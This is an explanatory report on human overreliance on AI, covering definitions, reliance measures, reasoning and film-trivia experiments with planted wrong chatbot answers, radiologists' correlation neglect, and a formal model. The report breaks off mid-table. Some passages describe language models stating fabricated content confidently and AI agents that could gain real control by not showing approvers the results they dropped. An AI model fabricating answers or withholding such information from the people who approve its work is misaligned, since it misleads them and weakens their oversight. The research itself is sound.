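# Overreliance on AI and differences in expertise in human-AI teams

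## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's output, or handing the system a task, when the system is not reliable enough at that task to justify doing so. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting or ignoring AI help that would have improved the result. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is more likely to be right and overriding it when the person is. Researchers in aviation, industrial control and medicine measured such errors for decades before language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, came into general use, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work. AI systems now do a wider range of work, including drafting legal briefs, writing software and running parts of scientific projects, sometimes for people who could not do the work themselves. How much a person should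 rely on the system depends a good deal on whether the person or the system has more expertise in the task.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which it defines as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for language models, since a wish to save time or reduce workload also affects what users accept. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people accepted and rejected.

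### From autopilots to language models

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people who must operate the system. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

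Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots in simulated flight, introduced the term automation bias. They defined it as the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic hiring, repeats this definition. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation.

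In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both in a flight simulation with 80 students. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. On six of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce the event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid gave more correct responses, averaging 88.67 compared with 83.68 for those without it.

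The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust does not explain why they relied on it instead of watching the gauges themselves. The double effect on accuracy seen in cockpits also appeared in clinical work. In a 2017 experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%.

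Some researchers dislike the word overreliance for this reason. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object that it implies the user is complacent and needs more training, when the cause may lie elsewhere. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and found that it increased errors by some readers on some cases even though readers reported mistrusting it. One explanation they offer is that false prompts take up time and attention, so the reader searches the rest of the image less thoroughly. Another is that a reader may put off a borderline decision until the prompts appear, and then demand stronger signs of cancer if no prompt appears. The objection is a good one about causes, but the behavioural definition still holds, because a person can rely too much on a tool through overload or bad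 design as easily as through laziness.

Language models have made overreliance a broader problem than it was with older decision aids, which mostly gave a label or an alarm. A language model produces fluent prose on nearly any subject, and its answers are often partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues note that fabricated content is worded as confidently as fact, and give the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief that cited six nonexistent cases.

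### Two standards of overreliance

Studies often count every acceptance of a wrong answer as overreliance. This is easy to measure, but it counts bad luck as overreliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this standard outcome-graded and contrast it with a strategy-graded standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the AI could be *expected* to outperform the person. They imagine two loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, a bank officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately once and overrelied once, even though the applications were identical.

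In their more extreme example, a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, if the two err independently, the AI is right in about 67,000 disagreements for every one in which the person is right. Following the AI was therefore reasonable, and would be again in the same situation.

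Under the strategy-graded standard, it is hard to decide what evidence the expectation should rest on. It should rest at least on the system's past accuracy, but details of the case can outweigh that record. Fok and Weld mention photographers who normally leave a camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it errs. The type of answer matters too, since someone who knows that a system rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and focus on checking its all-clears. It seems right to count evidence the person could easily have obtained as well as what they looked at, because otherwise people could excuse their reliance by not checking. The lawyers, for example, could have looked up the six cases. Skitka's students had gauges on the screen that they knew were accurate, so their commission errors fail by either standard. Their omission errors are more debatable,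 because the tracking task demanded constant attention and relying on an aid that works 94% of the time may be a sensible way to ration it.

The definition of overreliance at the start of this section follows the standard that judges a person's strategy, because it depends on how much reliance the system's reliability warrants. Most experiments, however, can observe only outcomes.

### One hundred cases

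The most common outcome measures are two rates. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, describes them as how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The second, called the catch rate, is the share of the AI's errors on which the person still ends with the right answer.

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. A person working alone is right on 60 of those 80 and on 12 of the 20 the AI gets wrong. When the same person sees the AI's answers, they are right on 76 of the 80 and 4 of the 20.

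| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Person alone | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Person with the AI | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Always choosing the right source | 80 | 12 | 92 |

The person's accuracy has risen from 72% to 80% overall, but it has fallen from 60% to 20% on the cases where the AI is wrong. The AI alone would also have scored 80%, so the person could have matched this result by copying every answer without reading the questions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, notes that when a system is accurate, high scores can come from mere compliance.

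Write *p* for the AI's accuracy, *a* for the share of its correct answers that survive the person's review, and *c* for the catch rate. The accuracy of the pair is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*,

here 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80. The pair beats the AI only if the person catches more errors than they spoil correct answers. In the example they catch four and spoil four. This condition gets harsher as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, a person who wrongly rejects one correct answer in 100 has to catch more than 99% of the errors merely to come out ahead.

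The two rates leave out what the person would have answered alone, so many experiments record an initial answer, show the advice and then record a final answer. This design gives two further measures, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) credits to Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the initial answer, out of those where the person began right and the AI was wrong. If the questions in the example have two possible answers, and the person never changes an answer that the AI shares, relative AI reliance is 16 of 20, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 4 of 12, or 33%. The catch rate is lower than 33% because its denominator also includes the eight cases that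 the person would have got wrong anyway.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definitions of overreliance and underreliance can contradict each other. A team that does worse than the AI alone seems to rely on it too little, yet researchers who look for the cause often find people accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore consider only cases where the person and the AI disagree, because when both give the same answer, nobody can tell which one the person followed. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compare it with the level of a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

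In the example, the person and the AI disagree on 32 cases. The AI is right in 20 of them, and the person followed it in 24. If the cases carried cues good enough to show when the AI was right, the ideal would be to follow it in exactly those 20 and get 92 cases correct. By that standard, the person overrelied. Someone who also followed the AI 24 times, including all 20 times it was right, would have got 88 correct. Four of the 12 lost cases therefore come from following the AI too often, and eight come from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss.

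If the person has no cues to tell which disagreements the AI has right, following it in 24 of the 32 is underreliance. The AI is right in 20 of them and the person in 12, so the person should follow the AI every time. Whether the person could have reached 92 depends on the task and the person's knowledge, and cannot be determined from counts of right and wrong answers. A low catch rate alone is therefore a reason to look for overreliance, but does not prove it.

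*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) uses a simple model to show the trade-off between deferring to AI too little and too much. A worker defers to the AI whenever their own chance of being right is below a cutoff. As the cutoff rises from zero, the accuracy of the final decisions increases until the cutoff equals the AI's accuracy. Beyond that point, decision accuracy falls because the worker also defers on cases they were more likely than the AI to get right.

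### Who knows more

A person and an AI show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. This is a demanding test, and the pair in the example fails it. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) showed that if the AI is the more accurate partner, and the final decision always follows any answer they agree on, complementarity requires the person to overrule the AI rightly more often than wrongly. Only three of the seven clinical datasets they checked showed complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who overruled it wrongly more often than rightly.

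Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI weakens human correction, but their counts look more like underreliance. In the knee-scan study, the radiologists kept a right answer against wrong advice 202 times and gave one up only 21 times. But they also kept a wrong answer against correct advice 238 times and accepted the correction only 46 times. Their final score was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. The other three failures follow the same pattern. A human-AI pair can do worse than its better member through too little reliance as well as too much, and the total score doesn't distinguish between the two.

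The potential for complementarity depends on expertise asymmetry, the difference between what the person and the AI each know or can do on the task at hand. When the person knows more, as when an experienced lawyer reads a draft on a familiar point of law, they may accept an error they would never have made alone. When the AI knows more, the person's objections will often be mistaken, and the AI's errors are hard for them to see. When each knows different things, combining their knowledge can improve the result, provided that they do not fail on the same cases. This is the situation in the 100-case example, where the AI is more accurate overall but the person alone was right on 12 of the 20 cases that it got wrong.

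Overall accuracy is a poor guide to such differences. A person who goes by past performance alone can do no better than follow the stronger partner every time, so the pair matches that partner but never beats it. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust in particular functions of a system instead of the whole. *From Process to Evidence* calls for the same kind of trust from lawyers, who would need to know which tasks a tool does well.

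Knowing how to check an answer is also different from knowing how to find one. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but gives explanations that let anyone recognise a correct answer. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, rises to 82% with it, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, rises to 55%. Both use the AI perfectly. Blake gains more because he makes more errors that it can correct, but he is still much less accurate than Avery.

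### Advice, delegation and control

All of these measures assume advice-taking, in which the person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In delegation, the person hands over all or part of the task before seeing an answer. Overreliance can then occur when the person delegates, and it should be judged only by what they could know about the system's reliability at that point. Checking the answer later may correct the result, but it does not make the original decision a good one.

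The older measures of reliance don't always suit conversation with a language model. Ibrahim and colleagues list three: agreement with the AI, the fraction of answers that people switch, and "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves towards the AI's figure. (A person who first guesses 100, sees the AI's answer of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.) Agreement compares only the final answer with the AI's, so it can't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already thought the same. Switching and weight of advice avoid this problem by also recording the person's initial answer. But a user who works on a draft with a chatbot may have no separate initial answer and receive no single piece of advice, and may reject the chatbot's conclusion while keeping its framing of the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose defining overreliance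 as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. This definition can be applied to open-ended work, but it again judges reliance by its outcome, so it has the problem shown by the two identical loans.

People delegate the most to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, code and web access. In AI-assisted work, the person directs and the AI helps, while in AI-led work, the AI chooses the steps and the person supervises lightly. The person usually keeps the right to approve the result in both cases, which can hide how much control has shifted to the AI.

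Economists have studied the same problem in firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal, such as a chief executive, must choose among projects, and an agent, such as a division manager, investigates them and recommends one. The principal can always overrule the agent, but learning about the projects takes time, and she succeeds only with probability *E*, while the agent succeeds with probability *e*. When she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. When only the agent is informed, she does best to approve his proposal, because an uninformed choice of her own might be much worse. The agent therefore decides in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. If she is informed about one decision in ten and he is informed about nine in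 ten, he effectively controls 81% of decisions, although she keeps formal authority over all of them. Overload and urgency raise this share.

Rubber-stamping is rational in this model, much as following the 99.999% AI was. But this depends on the assumption that an agent who has learned nothing prefers to admit it and recommend doing nothing. That assumption fits AI systems badly. Language models do not reliably signal when they don't know something, so a principal who approves every recommendation may be approving a guess.

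*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) was an early attempt to apply the distinction to people and machines. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still give final approval. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) apply the idea to research. They argue that human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation. Otherwise approval may become a formality, and the person may have to answer for outcomes they could not control. One of the systems they describe, AutoResearchClaw, lets AI agents run the stages of a research project and stops at set checkpoints, where a human researcher decides whether to continue.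 How much control this gives the researcher depends on what the agents show them, including whether they show the hypotheses and results they have already dropped.

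## Reasoning tests with wrong AI answers

Experimenters who control when an AI is right or wrong can directly measure how often people catch its errors. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short reasoning test in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question in the original test asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The right answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Many people have already seen this question, so Shaw and Nave used reworded ones.

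In Study 1, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest had an optional ChatGPT window beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. Shaw explains in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that participants did not know this.

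People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened the chat on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one the question already suggests, so someone who would have said ten cents anyway counts as having followed the advice. People working alone got 54% of the questions wrong, and Shaw told The Capitol Forum that people who err on this test generally give the tempting answer. The study didn't record what participants would have answered before they saw the advice, so the data can't separate people it misled from people who would have given the same wrong answer without it. The accuracy figures are more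 reliable because participants were randomly assigned to have the chatbot or work alone. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points over all questions. If it didn't lower accuracy when people left the chat closed, it led to about 27 fewer correct answers for every 100 times someone opened the chat and received a wrong answer.

Whether access to the chatbot helps or hurts overall depends on how often it is wrong. This chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with access still averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for those without it. If people behaved the same way with a more or less accurate chatbot, access would raise the average score as long as the chatbot answered more than about 36% of the questions correctly.

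Confidence rose more than accuracy did. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Chatbot users who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In Study 3, which collected a confidence rating after every answer, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

### Traits, deadlines and payment

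Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed the chatbot. In Study 1, one standard deviation more trust multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5. One standard deviation more fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, cut those odds by about three-quarters. People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thought, also did better when the chatbot was wrong. In Study 1, this seems to have been because they opened the chat less often. Once they had asked for advice, they were not reliably better at rejecting it when it was wrong. With all three studies pooled, however, they did reject wrong advice more often.

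Study 2 gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. The deadline lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% on a single question without the chatbot, and by a similar amount, from 52% to 39%, when the chatbot was available. Hurried people opened the chat slightly less often than people with no deadline and followed wrong advice at about the same rate (72% compared with 75%). The deadline lowered accuracy by similar amounts whether the chatbot was right or wrong, and accuracy fell furthest, from 51.5% to 34.0%, among people who used the chat once or never. In the pooled data, when hurried people consulted a wrong chatbot, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6% of the time, about 12 points less than without the deadline. Running out of time counted as an error, which may explain part of the fall. Correct advice helped a great deal under the deadline, and hurried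 people who used the chat at least twice got 71% right when it was correct.

In Study 3, 450 people took the test online. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table compares them with the unpaid group and with Study 1. The accuracy columns cover all questions, and the last column covers only questions where people opened the chat.

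| | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

Payment with feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, and they also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they got better at telling good advice from bad. But the damage from wrong advice didn't shrink, because people also did much better on their own. Scores were 12 points lower with a wrong AI than with no AI in the unpaid group, and 19 points lower in the paid group. Over all assisted questions, the paid group scored 63%, about the same as without the chatbot, so a half-reliable assistant gave motivated people no net benefit. These comparisons are rough because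 the no-AI figures in Study 3 rest on one question per person. The design also can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, since everyone who got one got the other.

### Cognitive surrender and "System 3"

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's output as their own judgement with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a limited task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning. They say that surrender isn't always irrational and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

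Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Building on their findings, Shaw and Nave add a System 3, artificial cognition, which takes place outside the brain and can assist or replace the other two. In their interview with The Capitol Forum, Nave says that AI combines features of Systems 1 and 2 because it seems analytical but takes almost no effort to use. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of Shaw and Nave's own business school, reports their claim that System 3 is now as influential in decisions as intuition and deliberation, but the experiments did not measure that.

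The experiments also don't show that a third system is needed. No condition gave people advice from a person or a printed answer sheet, so the experiments can't isolate an effect specific to AI. The Capitol Forum's editor asked whether people surrender to human experts in the same way. Nave replied that an AI is always available and never tires, and Shaw that it covers every field with far less friction. Those are good reasons to expect people to consult AI more often than they consult experts, but an older theory predicts the same thing, since it holds that people save effort and defer to sources they believe are reliable.

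The measure of surrender also has a problem, because it classifies how people were thinking by their final answers. Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it on 73% of trials, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. On another 20%, people rejected the advice and answered correctly, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading. Someone who checked the chatbot's answer carefully but made a slip would therefore count as having surrendered, and someone who ignored the chatbot and solved the problem unaided would count as having offloaded.

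*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests the older account more directly. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four of these, the model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In one experiment, the model then argued for the wrong answer to a fifth question, which the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. Some participants had no conversation and saw only the line "The correct answer is", followed by the model's choice.

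Among participants who had received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer after talking with a model that had a perfect record, compared with 21% when the model had a record of errors. With the bare line, the figures were 25% and 6%. By this measure, the effect of a good record was not significantly larger in conversation, which suggests that people were learning how well a cue predicted the answer, much as they would with any adviser or instrument. Conversation was still more persuasive overall, changing 42% of answers compared with 17% for the bare line.

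There is some evidence that people follow AI advice more often than human advice. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The rates in their studies are hard to compare with earlier research on advice, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. That research measured movement away from an initial estimate, and Shaw and Nave's participants never had to commit to one.

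The distinction between surrender and offloading may still be useful for understanding learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics practice, uses it to explain why generative AI reduced what students retained when calculators, which left the reasoning to the student, had not. This explanation depends on which part of the work a person hands over, so it would hold whether or not AI counts as a third system of thought.

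### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants, who could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. It is white and red, but the AI suggested blue, yellow, or white with dark blue trim. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that online text rarely mentions because language models tend to invent answers to such questions. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

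In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so a second experiment used stored answers. In that experiment, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with access to it. The other three experiments also varied payment. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

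| | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid groups, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it, so the AI displaced about two-thirds of the answers that people would have got right on their own. If people had used the AI only for questions they could not answer, they would have replaced blanks with wrong answers and kept their correct ones. Confidence, which only Study 2 measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

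The 9.2% may not reflect much independent thought either. One of the 18 stored answers was that the turtle in *Momo* is green, which the researchers accepted as correct, and the answer about white uniforms with blue trim was half right. Someone who copied all 18 answers would therefore have scored between about 6% and 11%.

Payment made people more careful. Paid participants asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants, and on 4.5 compared with 5.3 in Study 3. Payment also raised accuracy with AI in all three studies. Payment had little effect on abstention. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken any such effect, but they found no sign of this in any study. AI itself affected abstention far more than payment did. At the rates in the table, a paid participant in Study 3 would lose about 3 cents over the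 six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, but nothing by leaving every question blank.

### Whether people had reason to expect a good answer

The researchers planted the errors in all of these experiments, and participants may have had good reason to expect the AI to be right. Every accepted error was overreliance by the outcome-graded standard, but many of these decisions may have been reasonable by the strategy-graded one. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the drop in abstention "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool", but this doesn't follow, since participants didn't know the tool was unreliable. Three leading models that the researchers tried on the same questions all failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so someone used to those models could reasonably have expected help.

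The payment results don't refute the objection. Payment makes errors more expensive, but people don't learn from it how reliable the AI is. With 10 cents to win and 10 to lose, answering makes sense whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, so answering made sense given what they believed. The results do show that some of the unpaid copying was careless, because people given the same bad advice did better when they had money at stake.

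How easily people could have checked the advice matters more. The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's test were easy to check. In the bat-and-ball question, for example, a ball at the tempting price of ten cents would mean a bat at $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20 instead of $1.10. Following the chatbot on these questions was therefore overreliance by either standard, at least for participants who earned money for being right. It is more excusable for an unpaid volunteer to skip the sum to save effort. Participants couldn't check the film answers this way, so those who didn't remember the film and accepted a wrong answer from the AI were mostly unlucky. Better evidence of overreliance comes from people who accepted wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone.

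Unlike payment, feedback gives people a reason to change their expectations of the AI. The paid group in Shaw and Nave's Study 3 could see their errors and still followed 58% of the wrong advice, but they had only six assisted questions to learn from. Jones and colleagues tested feedback without paying for accuracy. In their first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant was unsure about, and the model always disagreed with them. With feedback, participants accepted the model's answer 95% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 61% of the time if it had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Trust started high and fell only when people learned that the model had been wrong.

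Participants without feedback could identify a bad model only by the quality of its arguments, because the good and bad models each agreed with them on two answers they were sure of and disagreed on two others. They noticed the difference in quality to some extent when they felt they knew the subject. On the first question, where they held a confident view, true arguments changed their minds 84% of the time and false ones 57%. On the questions where they were unsure, the difference disappeared. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult AI about things they don't already know, and that feedback on advice about money, diet or careers may come late and depend on many other causes.

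## Radiologists, nurses and teachers who review an AI's judgement

Professionals who review an AI's judgement have training in the task and often have information the AI lacks. Both should help them tell good advice from bad. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by giving 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, both, or neither. The AI, CheXpert, had learned from about 224,000 labelled X-rays and based its estimates only on the image.

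The two broad findings in the main analysis are cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a measure of how well a reader ranks patients with a condition above those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical combination of the radiologists' reports and the AI's predictions would have scored 0.88, so the reports contained some information that the AI's predictions lacked.

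Seeing the AI's predictions nevertheless did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, whereas seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. The AI's predictions did influence the radiologists, moving their estimates about 18% closer to its own. They had studied 50 examples of its output beforehand, and only 16% said afterwards that it was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

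Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. When the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent, the radiologists became more accurate. When it gave an intermediate probability, they were less accurate than without it. The AI also improved their accuracy in cases where they had been unsure on their own, and reduced it where they had been confident that the patient was healthy.

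### Two errors in combining opinions

On average, extra information can't worsen the decisions of someone who uses it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for errors in how the radiologists combined the AI's assessment with their own, and found two.

One error was that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, they gave their own opinion 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition has a 50% chance of being present, and the AI supplies new evidence that favours it by ten to one. The probability should rise to 91%, but with a weight of 0.26 it rises only to 65%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which the AI gave qualitative recommendations instead of exact probabilities, also found that people gave AI too little weight. This error wastes good advice, but it can't explain why radiologists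 did worse with the AI than without it, because moving too little in the right direction still brings a person closer to the truth.

The harm came from the other error, which economists call correlation neglect: treating related judgements as if they were independent. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so a misleading shadow can fool both of them. Suppose each is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of cases and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If half of the radiologist's errors are also the AI's errors, they are both right on 70% of cases and both wrong on 10%, so when they agree they are right only 87.5% of the time. If they always err together, they are right 80% of the time when they agree, the same as either one alone.

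Overrating agreement makes a radiologist overconfident, but correlation neglect can also change the diagnosis. For example, a patient might have a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the evidence. The X-ray favours the disease by three to one, and the clinical history favours its absence by five to one. Together they give odds of three to five, or a probability of 38%, so the radiologist rightly leans against the disease. The AI then reads the same X-ray and also reports three to one. This adds no new information, but if the radiologist treats it as independent evidence, they count the X-ray twice, and the odds become nine to five, or a probability of 64%.

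Middling AI predictions are particularly misleading. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and an X-ray has convinced the radiologist that this patient's probability is 50%. The AI gives 30%. By itself, that looks like evidence for the condition, because it is well above the usual 10%. A radiologist who treated it as independent evidence would go up to 79% at full weight, or to 59% at the measured weight of 0.26. But the AI's estimate comes from the same X-ray, which the radiologist has already taken into account, and it is lower than the radiologist's own, so the right adjustment may well be downwards. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists studied made this mistake, raising their estimates on average when they should have lowered them.

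This is good evidence for correlation neglect, because giving the AI too little weight could not have moved anyone in the wrong direction. The radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This counts against another explanation for the upward moves that Agarwal and colleagues considered, which is that radiologists report the higher of the two probabilities, perhaps because they fear being sued for missing something. The cause of the neglect is less certain. The radiologists may have been bad at combining probabilities, or they may have misunderstood how the AI worked.

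In this report's terms, the same radiologists relied on the AI too little overall and too much on the cases where it could help least. With it, 48% of them did better. Neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, unless training can correct radiologists' errors in using it. The conclusion depends on treating the specialists' opinion as the truth, though it held up under several other ways of constructing that standard.

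The mix of errors varies between professions. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring describes a related experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. They did worse on such cases than the AI would have done alone. The fact-checkers' main error was overrating their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own evidence about right and underrated the AI's.

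### When to show the AI's answer

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, put both errors into one model and asked when showing people an AI's answer does more good than harm. In the model, the person and the AI each hold pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Two parameters describe the person:

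- Awareness of correlation, α, runs from 0 for someone who treats all the AI's evidence as new to 1 for someone who allows for the overlap correctly.
- Trust, β, is the weight the person gives the AI as a fraction of the weight that would be rational given the overlap they perceive. It is 1 for someone who gives the AI full weight.

Let *x* and *y* be the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence on a question, positive for yes and negative for no. Let *H* and *A* be their capabilities, meaning how informative the evidence of each is on average. The person answers yes if *ux* + *vy* is greater than zero, where

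*u* = (*H* − αλ*A*) / (*H* − α²λ²*A*)

*v* = β*H*(1 − αλ) / (*H* − α²λ²*A*).

α is zero for someone with no awareness of the overlap, so the sum becomes *x* + β*y*. This person gives the AI the same weight whether its evidence is entirely new or almost entirely repeats their own. Someone with full awareness and full trust does at least as well, on average, as the better of the person and the AI working alone.

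Take a person with a capability of 1, which in this model means being right 76.0% of the time. The person has full trust and no awareness, and already has 90% of the AI's evidence. The formulas then give these results for three AIs:

| AI's capability | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67.3% | 76.0% | 75.2% | Withhold the AI's answer |
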